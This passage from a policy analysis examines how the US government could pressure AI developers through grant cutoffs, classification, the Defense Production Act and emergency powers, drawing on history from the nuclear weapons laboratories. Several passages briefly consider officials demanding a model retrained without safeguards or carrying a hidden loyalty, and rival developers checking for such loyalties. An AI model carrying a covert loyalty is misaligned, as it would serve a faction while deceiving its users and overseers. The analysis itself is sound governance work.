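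Under Barrett's division, a district court can strike down a directive that harmed every performer with the same funder, so one performer's successful lawsuit may help the others. But the ruling alone does not restart anyone's payments. A separate statute stops the claims court from hearing a case while another court is considering substantially the same facts, so a performer may have to bring its two cases one after the other.

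Several later rulings have followed the same division. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that a 2025 pause in grant funding was unlawful but that the district court could not order the government to pay the states the withheld money, according to Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). In August the same court barred mass freezes of grants worth tens of billions of dollars, again without requiring payment. Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026) reported that the agencies had terminated some of the grants by then.

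Other judges have been more willing to help recipients. A district court in Illinois kept a grant-termination case in 2026 (Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update*, 2026). A Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration could not use a policy change to rewrite the terms of grants it had already awarded (Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*).

The largest of these disputes began in March 2025, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to terminate $20 billion in climate grants to eight recipients. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order protecting the money, and six of the ten participating judges found that the EPA had probably violated the law that created the programme. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* points out that the one-page judgment implies such cases can stay in district court. The administration has asked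 the Supreme Court to review the judgment. A ruling in its favour could help it defeat other grant lawsuits, according to *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (Phillis, 2026).

Recipients sent to the claims court face further uncertainty about damages. In January 2026, Bob Wagman, president of that court's bar association, knew of no ruling on what damages a cancelled research grant might bring (Bracewell, 2026). Only the university can sue, because it is the legal party to the grant. A researcher whose project has ended can do nothing in that court if the university's leaders choose not to sue.

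### How long a performer could hold out

A performer that spends $2 billion a year and holds $400 million in reserve would be short by $1.6 billion a year if the government had been paying 80% of its costs and stopped. Its reserve would last three months. If the government had been paying only 10%, the reserve would last two years.

| Share of costs the government paid | Monthly shortfall after a cutoff | How long the reserve lasts |
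|---|---|---|
| 80% | $133 million | 3 months |
| 40% | $67 million | 6 months |
| 20% | $33 million | 12 months |
| 10% | $17 million | 24 months |

The climate grants give a rough idea of how long a performer might have to wait. The EPA sent its termination notices on 11 March 2025, and a district judge ordered the release of the money five weeks later. If that order had taken effect, even the performer with 80% federal funding would have survived. But the government appealed the next day, the money stayed frozen, and in September a three-judge panel set the order aside. This performer would have run out of money about three months before the panel ruled.

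The full appeals court restored the order on 4 August 2026, nearly 17 months after the cutoff. The performer with 10% federal funding would still have had about seven months of reserve left. The recipients still did not get their money, because the two sides agreed to keep the funds frozen during the next appeal (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket*). On 3 December, almost 21 months after the cutoff, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to take the case (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). A performer with 80% federal funding would have needed a reserve of $2.8 billion to last that long.

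This is only one case, and an unusually large one, but Harvard's lawsuit has also been slow. In September 2025, a judge ordered the return of nearly $2.7 billion in research grants, and the government was still contesting that order in court in October 2026 (The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026)).

The example also assumes the performer keeps spending at the same rate. If a performer with 80% federal funding immediately halved its spending, its reserve would last eight months, though it would probably lose many of its researchers. Investors might rescue a company with a promising commercial product. A cutoff alone would hardly matter to a developer like Anthropic, which earns almost all its revenue from other sources.

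Contract disputes can last much longer. A contractor may have up to a year to submit its settlement proposal after a termination for convenience, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. In an extreme case, the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, blaming its two manufacturers for delays, and the resulting lawsuit lasted until 2014. The companies argued that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology, but the government treated that knowledge as too secret to disclose in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the suit began.

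### Who may classify information, and who may see it

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out the main rules for classifying information. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information if they expect its release to damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. It forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But a president can replace the order, and outsiders cannot easily notice a violation when they cannot see the information.

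A developer's privately funded research usually falls outside the classification system. Work under a government contract is done for the government, so officials can classify it if it meets the other tests. If a government programme paid for more of a developer's research, officials could therefore classify more of it.

Anyone who works with classified information needs a personnel clearance, which follows a background investigation. Their employer needs a facility clearance, which also covers its senior managers and any foreign ownership. A company without a facility clearance cannot do classified work for any agency. Clearances therefore give the government strong influence even over a company that does not need the contract money but wants its staff to keep working on national-security problems.

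Courts rarely second-guess decisions about individual clearances. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine repair facility after the Navy denied him a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the federal board that reviews dismissals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch must predict who can keep a secret. Congress could provide for closer review. Courts have disagreed about how far *Egan* blocks constitutional claims, such as an allegation that officials withdrew a clearance to punish criticism.

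### Secrets that begin in private hands

The Atomic Energy Act extends secrecy to people who have no connection with the government. It defines "restricted data" as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials they need, and the use of those materials to generate energy. A physicist working alone could produce restricted data without knowing it, so people often call such information "born secret".

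In 1979 the government applied this law to *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public documents and interviews. A federal judge barred the magazine from publishing his article. The editors declined clearances because the secrecy terms could have stopped them from publishing, so they could not read some of the evidence against them.

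Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funded, complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government's own court statements had helped to confirm Morland's design. The department classified their letter. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons in his spare time, then wrote a letter describing a similar design, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it that September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

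Secrecy failed here because several people outside the weapons programme could work out the same physics. Outside expertise would help less in exposing an improper request from officials to AI developers, because nobody can deduce from public sources what an official said in a private meeting. Most AI research falls outside the definition of restricted data. Congress could write a similar law for advanced AI, and it would apply even to developers that had never taken government money.

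The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already covers some private work. If the head of an interested agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An order lasts a year, and agencies can keep renewing it. The strictest orders require the inventor to store the application securely and tell nobody.

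The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. A later talk on patents, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543, including 18 from fiscal 2025 on inventions in which the government had no stake. These totals built up over decades of renewals. Only about 50 of the 600,000 patent applications filed each year are placed under an order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The Invention Secrecy Act would have limited force against AI developers in any case, because it applies to people who seek patents, and a developer can keep its training methods as trade secrets instead.

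### Why secrecy harms exposure most

A company can turn down a classified contract without revealing anything about it, but it cannot expose misconduct without telling someone. If the facts are classified, an employee who tells a journalist risks prosecution and the loss of a clearance. In Besley and Prat's model, staying silent means giving up a commercial reward. Secrecy removes that reward, because a developer cannot win customers with a story it is not allowed to tell.

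Secrecy can also stop developers from comparing what they know. To see a secret, a person needs both the right clearance and a need for the information in an assigned task. Staff at two developers may therefore hold identical clearances and still be unable to discuss their contracts. Officials could divide an improper project among five developers so that nobody could recognise it without information from at least two of them. If the contracts forbade sharing that information, the project could stay hidden even if all five developers would have exposed it had they recognised it.

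Federal law still protects employees of contractors and grant recipients from retaliation if they tell Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or certain other officials about lawbreaking or gross waste on a federal award. It does not protect them if they go to the press. Intelligence work has separate rules. These laws protect the employee's job more than the employer's contract, so a chief executive might still worry that a report would hurt the company.

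The routes also depend partly on officials who answer to the president. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the intelligence community's inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The inspector general told Congress the complaint existed, and Congress received it about six weeks after the whistleblower filed it. Trump dismissed that inspector general the following year. In January 2025 he removed more than a dozen other inspectors general without the notice the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

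### Protecting the money from one president

Congress can make money available for several years, so that the organizations doing the work do not depend on a new budget every autumn, but that money can still be frozen. This happened to the climate grants, even though Congress had required the EPA to spend the money and the agency had already moved it into the recipients' bank accounts. The spending requirement was still a main reason why the recipients won in the appeals court.

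In July 2025, however, Congress repealed the section of the law that created the programme. Five of the ten judges thought this probably did not affect money already paid out, while four thought the EPA could now probably end the grants lawfully. A performer with a multi-year award is therefore safer from a president acting alone than from a president whose party also controls Congress. Wagman told Phillis that he would hate to see support only for programmes that last four years, and long AI projects would have the same problem.

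Funding from several federal agencies gives a recipient limited protection, because one presidential policy can affect several agencies at once. In 2025 the Education Department cancelled teacher-training grants and the National Institutes of Health cancelled medical research grants to carry out the same presidential orders on diversity programmes, even though the two agencies had very different missions and experts. Having several agencies as funders could still protect a recipient from a single hostile official. Money from state governments, foundations or commercial customers would offer more protection, because the president does not directly control it.

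Congress might instead give the money to a commission whose members the president could not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court has made such a commission much harder to create. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

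On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. An AI funding agency would have no such history. It might argue that awarding grants is different from regulating or suing companies, the powers the Court emphasised. But the majority also held that all executive power belongs to the president, and that reasoning would be hard to confine to regulators.

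The ruling also left open whether Congress can protect judges of the Court of Federal Claims from dismissal. These judges serve fifteen-year terms rather than for life, as ordinary federal judges do. Many performers that lose their grants must now bring their claims to this court. Dorsey (2025) notes that its judgments can be appealed to a court whose judges have life tenure.

Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. For example, a seven-member funding board might have four members from the president's party and three from the other, and need five votes to cut off a performer. The president's party could not cut off a performer alone. The president could dismiss the three members from the other party, but if the law also required five members to be present, the remaining four could not act. Performers that had already received their money would be safe, but those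 waiting for a renewal would get nothing until the Senate confirmed new members.

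## Legal evidence on the Defense Production Act and other emergency powers

Finding other customers can reduce the harm to a company from a cancelled contract, but it doesn't protect the company from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give orders to firms that have never sold anything to the government. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, or titles, which included powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953.

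| Surviving part | What it allows | How a president might use it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Orders that firms must accept and fill first, and allocation of materials, services and facilities | Demanding first call on a model, or on the chips that run it |
| Title III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments | Paying for new data centres |
| Title VII | Demands for information, and agreements among competitors with protection from antitrust law | Requiring reports on training runs, or arranging a joint security plan |

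The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

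Title III offers money as an inducement, which a developer can decline. In October 2026 the administration offered refineries up to $150 million, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Later that month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York had also received funds. The sums may grow, since the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress had provided since fiscal 2020.

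Officials have also used Title III to buy shares. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which put the Pentagon on course to become the company's largest shareholder. If the Pentagon bought similar stakes in several AI developers, it would gain a shareholder's influence over all of them.

### One order from start to finish

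A rated order is a contract or order that the Act requires a firm to accept and fill before its other customers' orders. A 2012 executive order divides the president's Title I powers among departments. The Energy Department handles energy supplies, for example, and the Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services, which would probably include AI. A president can change this division with a new executive order. In September 2026, President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

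The Commerce Department allows rated orders to be placed directly by the Pentagon, which places roughly 300,000 a year. Most are routine, and a contracting officer can issue one without asking the White House. Each order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the Act's rules apply. The ordinary rating is DO, and the Pentagon reserves a higher one, DX, for its most urgent programmes. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

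Suppose a developer has enough computing capacity to serve 100 units of demand a day, and its commercial customers use 95. If it receives a rated order for 20 units, it can supply 5 from spare capacity but must take the other 15 from those customers.

If the developer needs more computing to fill the order, it must pass the rating on to its suppliers. A company that rents out data centres would then have to serve this developer ahead of unrated customers, who might include rival developers. A rated order to one developer can therefore reduce the computing available to another that received none.

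The firm normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though an emergency order can set a deadline of hours. It must reject an order that it can't fill by the requested date, and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also reject an order if the buyer won't meet the firm's regular terms of sale, if the firm doesn't supply the product, or if the firm makes the product only for its own use and hasn't sold it in the past two years. The last of these grounds might let a developer refuse an order for a model it keeps in-house. The Commerce Department can override these optional grounds.

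Wilfully disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large developer, since Anthropic takes in $10,000 about every four seconds at its October 2026 rate of revenue. Executives would worry much more about prison, or about a court injunction, because defying one can bring further penalties for contempt.

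The Act also protects a firm that complies with a government order. Customers whose own orders it delayed as a result cannot win damages from it, even if a court later finds the government's order invalid. So a developer can't easily tell its investors that refusing the government's order would avoid lawsuits.

### Three demands on an AI company

How far Title I reaches depends on what the government asks for. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, analyzed the possible requests the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the company.

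The government's simplest demand would be for priority access to a product the company already sells. Anthropic would process the government's requests to its model, Claude, first, and other customers would get the remaining capacity. The law here is well established, and the Pentagon regularly uses its power to demand priority when it buys equipment, software and computing services.

The government could also demand the same model on new terms. Anthropic's contract barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and an order might require the company to provide Claude without these restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product, because the model's weights and abilities have not changed. It could also rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of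 its service, and that it does not sell a version without them to anyone.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but the power has little modern history. Officials used it during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium, and during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials had otherwise barely used it since the 1950s.

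A company's earlier sales could affect its legal position. The regulations forbid a firm from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated orders. A developer that had already sold an unrestricted model to one customer would find it hard to argue that it does not supply that product. Developers that received identical orders might therefore have legal cases of different strength.

The most extreme demand is for a model retrained to remove its built-in safeguards, which looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act lets the government force a company to make things it does not ordinarily make, but Baker objects that the law should state such a power clearly and does not. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

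Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any vast new power that an agency claims. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The company could also cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in courts' other powers, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act.

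Anthropic might also argue that its training decisions are expression, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to build a model with values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. No court has settled whether it covers training a model.

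The Act therefore seems to provide the weakest legal basis for the demands that would most help a faction take control. A model with a secret loyalty would be a new product, and no honest reading of "national defense" would cover it. A developer that had only ever sold access to its model could raise some of the same objections to a demand for the weights. But an official could present an improper request as an ordinary technical specification, and the developer might not know enough about its purpose to contest it.

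Legal uncertainty can also help the government. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour, and Baker makes the same point about the Act in general. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, expects a company to obey a formal order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Judges can sometimes suspend an order within days.

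### The reports AI developers had to file

The federal government has already used the Act on the whole AI industry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on Title VII to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

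The order required anyone above a threshold to report, including developers funded entirely by private investment, and it named no companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

One president imposed a reporting duty on every leading developer by a single order, and the next revoked it the same way. The underlying power survived, so a later president could restore the reports without new legislation. Republicans had called even this requirement overreach, though no leading developer challenged it in court. But writing a report takes little work and doesn't let the government use a model, so the developers' compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to an order to change one.

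A government that knows who is training the largest models, and where, might still find it easier to make demands later, because it knows which companies and data centres to approach first.

### Agreements among competitors

Title VII also lets officials bring rival companies together to solve a defence problem. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made that finding on 11 June 2026 in a memorandum about limited capacity and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Such a finding can support agreements with many firms.

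Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary at the Pentagon, said officials wanted companies to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply-chain problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose.

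AI developers could use such an agreement to warn one another about hidden flaws or attempted thefts. That would strengthen their technical independence, because each could check its own findings against more evidence. They could hardly use it to organise a joint refusal, since a government official sponsors the agreement and attends the meetings. It would also let officials make a request to every developer in one meeting. Companies can lawfully stay away, but a developer that wanted federal money or scarce chips might be reluctant to.

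### A law that keeps expiring

Congress has never made the main powers of the Defense Production Act permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has reauthorised parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. The law that ended the shutdown restored them until 30 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025), and Congress later extended them to 30 September.

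The next extension lasted only ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes the expiry date to 11 December in a single sentence, listed with other extensions such as grain inspection. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the extension was still in the bill when the House approved it. Trump signed the bill in early September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

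In early December 2026, the Act was therefore days from expiring again. According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), Congress would probably pass another short funding bill, lasting into February or March. On 3 December, Senate leaders took a first step towards combining a funding bill with the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Either bill could extend the Act again. If that extension ended in the spring, Democrats, who take over the House in January, would have a say in the next one.

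The Act expires regularly, which gives Congress a chance to restrict it, but members seldom vote on it by itself. A senator who wanted to limit Title I in August would have had to hold up funding for the whole government. The 2025 lapse came from a spending dispute, not from a decision that the president had misused the Act.

Some sections of the Defense Production Act never expire. They include the power to arrange voluntary agreements, the protection for firms that comply, and the separate rules on foreign investment. Presidents can also use other laws. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials that the armed forces need, and seize the plant of a company that refuses. Refusal carries up to three years in prison. In January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed and war against Iraq was a week away, President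 George H. W. Bush delegated this power and similar ones to his departments. Congress wrote Section 18 for physical goods. A court might not accept that access to an AI model is an "article", though it would more readily accept that a shipment of chips is one.

The most developed reform is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act. A president now needs a special finding of scarcity before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The bill would allow the president to use Title I's priority powers only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency, and not simply because an order seemed useful. But presidents declare national emergencies themselves, and dozens are in force, so a president determined to use the Act could probably satisfy the new test.

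The bill would also extend the Act's expiring powers to September 2031, so the threat of expiry would arise much less often. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and keep any shareholding the government acquired under the Act below 15% of a company. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026. In June, Representative Warren Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding it to the defence bill. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

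### Seized plants and the steel case

Presidents once went much further than placing orders and took over private businesses. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in 1917 and of the telephone and telegraph companies in 1918. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt sent troops to take over a strike-bound aircraft factory in California. He seized the country's coal mines in 1943.

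In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he defied a government labour ruling. The Army seized more of the company's property that December and ran it for months, even though the company resisted more stubbornly than most. A district judge ruled the seizure unlawful, an appeals court reversed the decision, and the Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

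Harry Truman lost the case that still sets the main limit on a president's emergency powers. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued, much as Bullock expects an AI company to do.

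In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had chosen not to. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property in some circumstances, but Truman had not followed their procedures. Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse the following year.

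Lower courts and lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. In his view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. An order for priority access to an AI model would fall in the first group because Title I plainly allows it, so *Youngstown* would give a developer little help. It would help much more against an order to retrain a model if a court decided the Act did not cover retraining. If Congress passed H.R. 7688, a president who used the priority powers without a declared emergency would be acting against Congress's wishes.

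### One finding and many orders

Truman's order seizing the steel mills is a good example of what worries critics, a single power that the government can use against many companies at once. It reached a whole industry in a day, and separate ownership did not protect the companies. But one Supreme Court decision ended the seizure for all of them eight weeks after the order, far sooner than the recipients of the frozen climate grants got their appeals court ruling.

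AI developers might not repeat the steel companies' success. Suppose five developers are each ordered to retrain a model, and each has a 40% chance of winning in court. The main question in every case would be whether the Act covers retraining, and the Supreme Court would answer it once for all of them, so the chance of a ruling for the developers would stay close to 40% however many sued. If the five cases were independent, the chance of at least one developer winning would be 92%.

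Having several developers would help more early in a legal challenge. They could sue in different courts, and their different products and contracts would give judges different facts to consider, so one might quickly win a temporary block on the government's order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), however, the Supreme Court largely stopped district judges from protecting people who are not parties to a case. A developer that won early would normally protect only itself, and the government could enforce the order against the others while it appealed.

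Rated orders still take more work than a general decree. Officials have to serve each order on a firm, specify what they want, and deal with objections about dates, terms and capacity. A developer can comply slowly or supply a poor product, and outsiders may struggle to tell reluctance from technical difficulty. Allocation could spare officials much of this work. If they found that advanced chips were scarce and critical, they could direct a few compute providers to reserve capacity for government work, which would affect every developer that rents from those providers.

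Title I also lets the government use a valid rated order to require one performer to do the work, even after every capable performer has declined. The other performers' refusals then have little effect, except as evidence that the industry considers the request improper.

Title I leaves more room for exposure, because it doesn't forbid a company to publish an unclassified order or complain about it to Congress. To keep an order secret, officials would also have to classify it.

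The Defense Production Act also reaches privately funded developers. The president may require work from anyone he finds capable of doing it, so Anthropic is as exposed to a rated order as a laboratory funded by federal grants. Its private income would pay for lawyers and let it survive a long dispute, but a court victory might come too late. Truman could return the steel mills he had seized, but a government that had received a copy of a model's weights could keep using what it had learned from them after a court ordered their return.

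## Historical records of weapons laboratories and communications companies

Most pressure on government contractors never reaches a court, so legal cases are weak evidence of how contractors usually respond to it. The closest precedent for a programme with many AI developers is the pair of laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. They have been rivals since 1952, but the same federal agency has always funded both, at first the Atomic Energy Commission and now the Department of Energy. The University of California also managed both for more than fifty years.

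### Why the government founded a second laboratory

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American scientists disagreed about whether to build a hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired an advisory committee that recommended against a crash programme, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little and, with support from the Air Force, lobbied for a second laboratory.

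In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, Hacker (1993) considers this familiar story incomplete. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had already persuaded the commission to pay for a giant particle accelerator at a disused naval air station in Livermore. The accelerator failed, but the commission still had the site. Lawrence's young colleagues from Berkeley had also impressed officials by running an experiment at a nuclear test in 1951. Oppenheimer and the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, had opposed a second laboratory, but both later testified that the available site and staff helped change their minds.

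Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, performed so poorly that some observers called them "fizzles". The commission kept funding the laboratory, and within two years it had more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million.

Los Alamos had not refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, and it tested the first full-scale device in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. But a government that founds a new laboratory because the existing one seems slow would probably also found one if the existing one refused.

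### How each laboratory checks the other

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that the commission told Livermore to pursue designs unlike those at Los Alamos, partly so that the country's weapons designers would not all have the same blind spots. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, identifies several pressures that shaped their strategies, including congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplication. Much of the laboratories' technical independence from each other therefore came from the people who funded them.

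The laboratories held more than fifty formal design competitions during the Cold War. They seldom reviewed each other's work formally, because a nuclear test would show whether a design worked. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories began to rely much more on criticism. By 2015 each took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal.

In a process that began in 2008, each director asks a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons his own laboratory is responsible for. The team uses its own computer models and reports directly to the director who asked for the assessment. He considers its findings and his own designers' response when he writes his annual letter on the state of the stockpile.

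The study committee called the laboratories' peer review "healthy and robust", though it found that Los Alamos and Livermore had few written rules about when to hold a review or how to act on one. It was more critical of a design contest for a replacement warhead, in which the teams had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before officials saw the final designs. The National Academies found that the way officials ran the contest had caused deep resentment at the laboratories.

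Many staff now move between the laboratories, and the Department of Energy encourages them to share computer codes and methods. Some observers told the committee that this could make the laboratories less independent, and the National Academies advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels. A funder may therefore weaken technical independence just by encouraging cooperation. Bartman (2023), a communications specialist at Los Alamos, writes that the two laboratories now collaborate more than they compete.

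Independent reviewers can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists judged the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, unsafe and advised against building it. They were mistaken, according to Washington Monthly.

### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s Livermore was developing a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy Soviet missiles. The idea became a prominent part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Each underground test destroyed the laser, so researchers had to rely on what the instruments recorded in the first instant.

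Those instruments measured light from beryllium reflectors in the path of the beam. Livermore scientist George Maenchen warned that the bomb would also heat the reflectors, which might then glow. In August 1984 Los Alamos physicists added a laser to one of their own tests, measured it differently and found little or no sign of a beam. After a Livermore test in March 1985 seemed to produce a far brighter beam, Los Alamos staff investigated again and concluded that oxygen in the reflectors had given a false signal.

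The National Academies' study credits Los Alamos with showing that the laser was infeasible. Records from the time are less conclusive. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) confirmed that past tests had measured the beam's power inaccurately, but found no "design flaw" in the instruments. GAO interviewed the critics named in a newspaper article and reported that they generally supported the research and that none questioned whether the laser had worked at all. Yet Paul Robinson, a senior manager at Los Alamos, had reportedly written to Livermore questioning exactly that. Much of the evidence is still classified. Los Alamos clearly helped to correct the measurements, but it is harder to say how far its work discredited the weapon.

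Los Alamos scientists could check Livermore's results because they had clearances, their own instruments and access to the test site. An AI developer looking for a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model would need similar access to the model and its training records. The laboratories also competed for money. The missile-defence office gave them $38 million in fiscal 1986, including $20 million to Livermore for the X-ray laser.

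The criticism did not quickly change the government's plans. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* reported that members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test until scientists had fixed the technical problems. The Pentagon saw no reason to wait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. GAO later agreed that a delay had not been needed. The project's budget fell sharply only in 1988, four years after the Los Alamos experiment, and the work continued on a smaller scale until 1992.

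### Roy Woodruff's unsent letters

A related dispute took place inside Livermore. In December 1983 Teller told the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who managed Livermore's nuclear design work, drafted a letter saying that scientists still had to do critical physics experiments. A year later, Teller told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a single desk-sized device might be able to destroy all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. In a draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely."

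According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send either letter, and Woodruff sent neither. Batzel said that Keyworth knew enough physics to interpret Teller's claims, and that Woodruff's letter to Nitze improperly discussed funding. Woodruff still gave Keyworth and Nitze his views in person, including about two hours with Nitze, but he left Nitze nothing in writing. He resigned as head of weapons development in October 1985.

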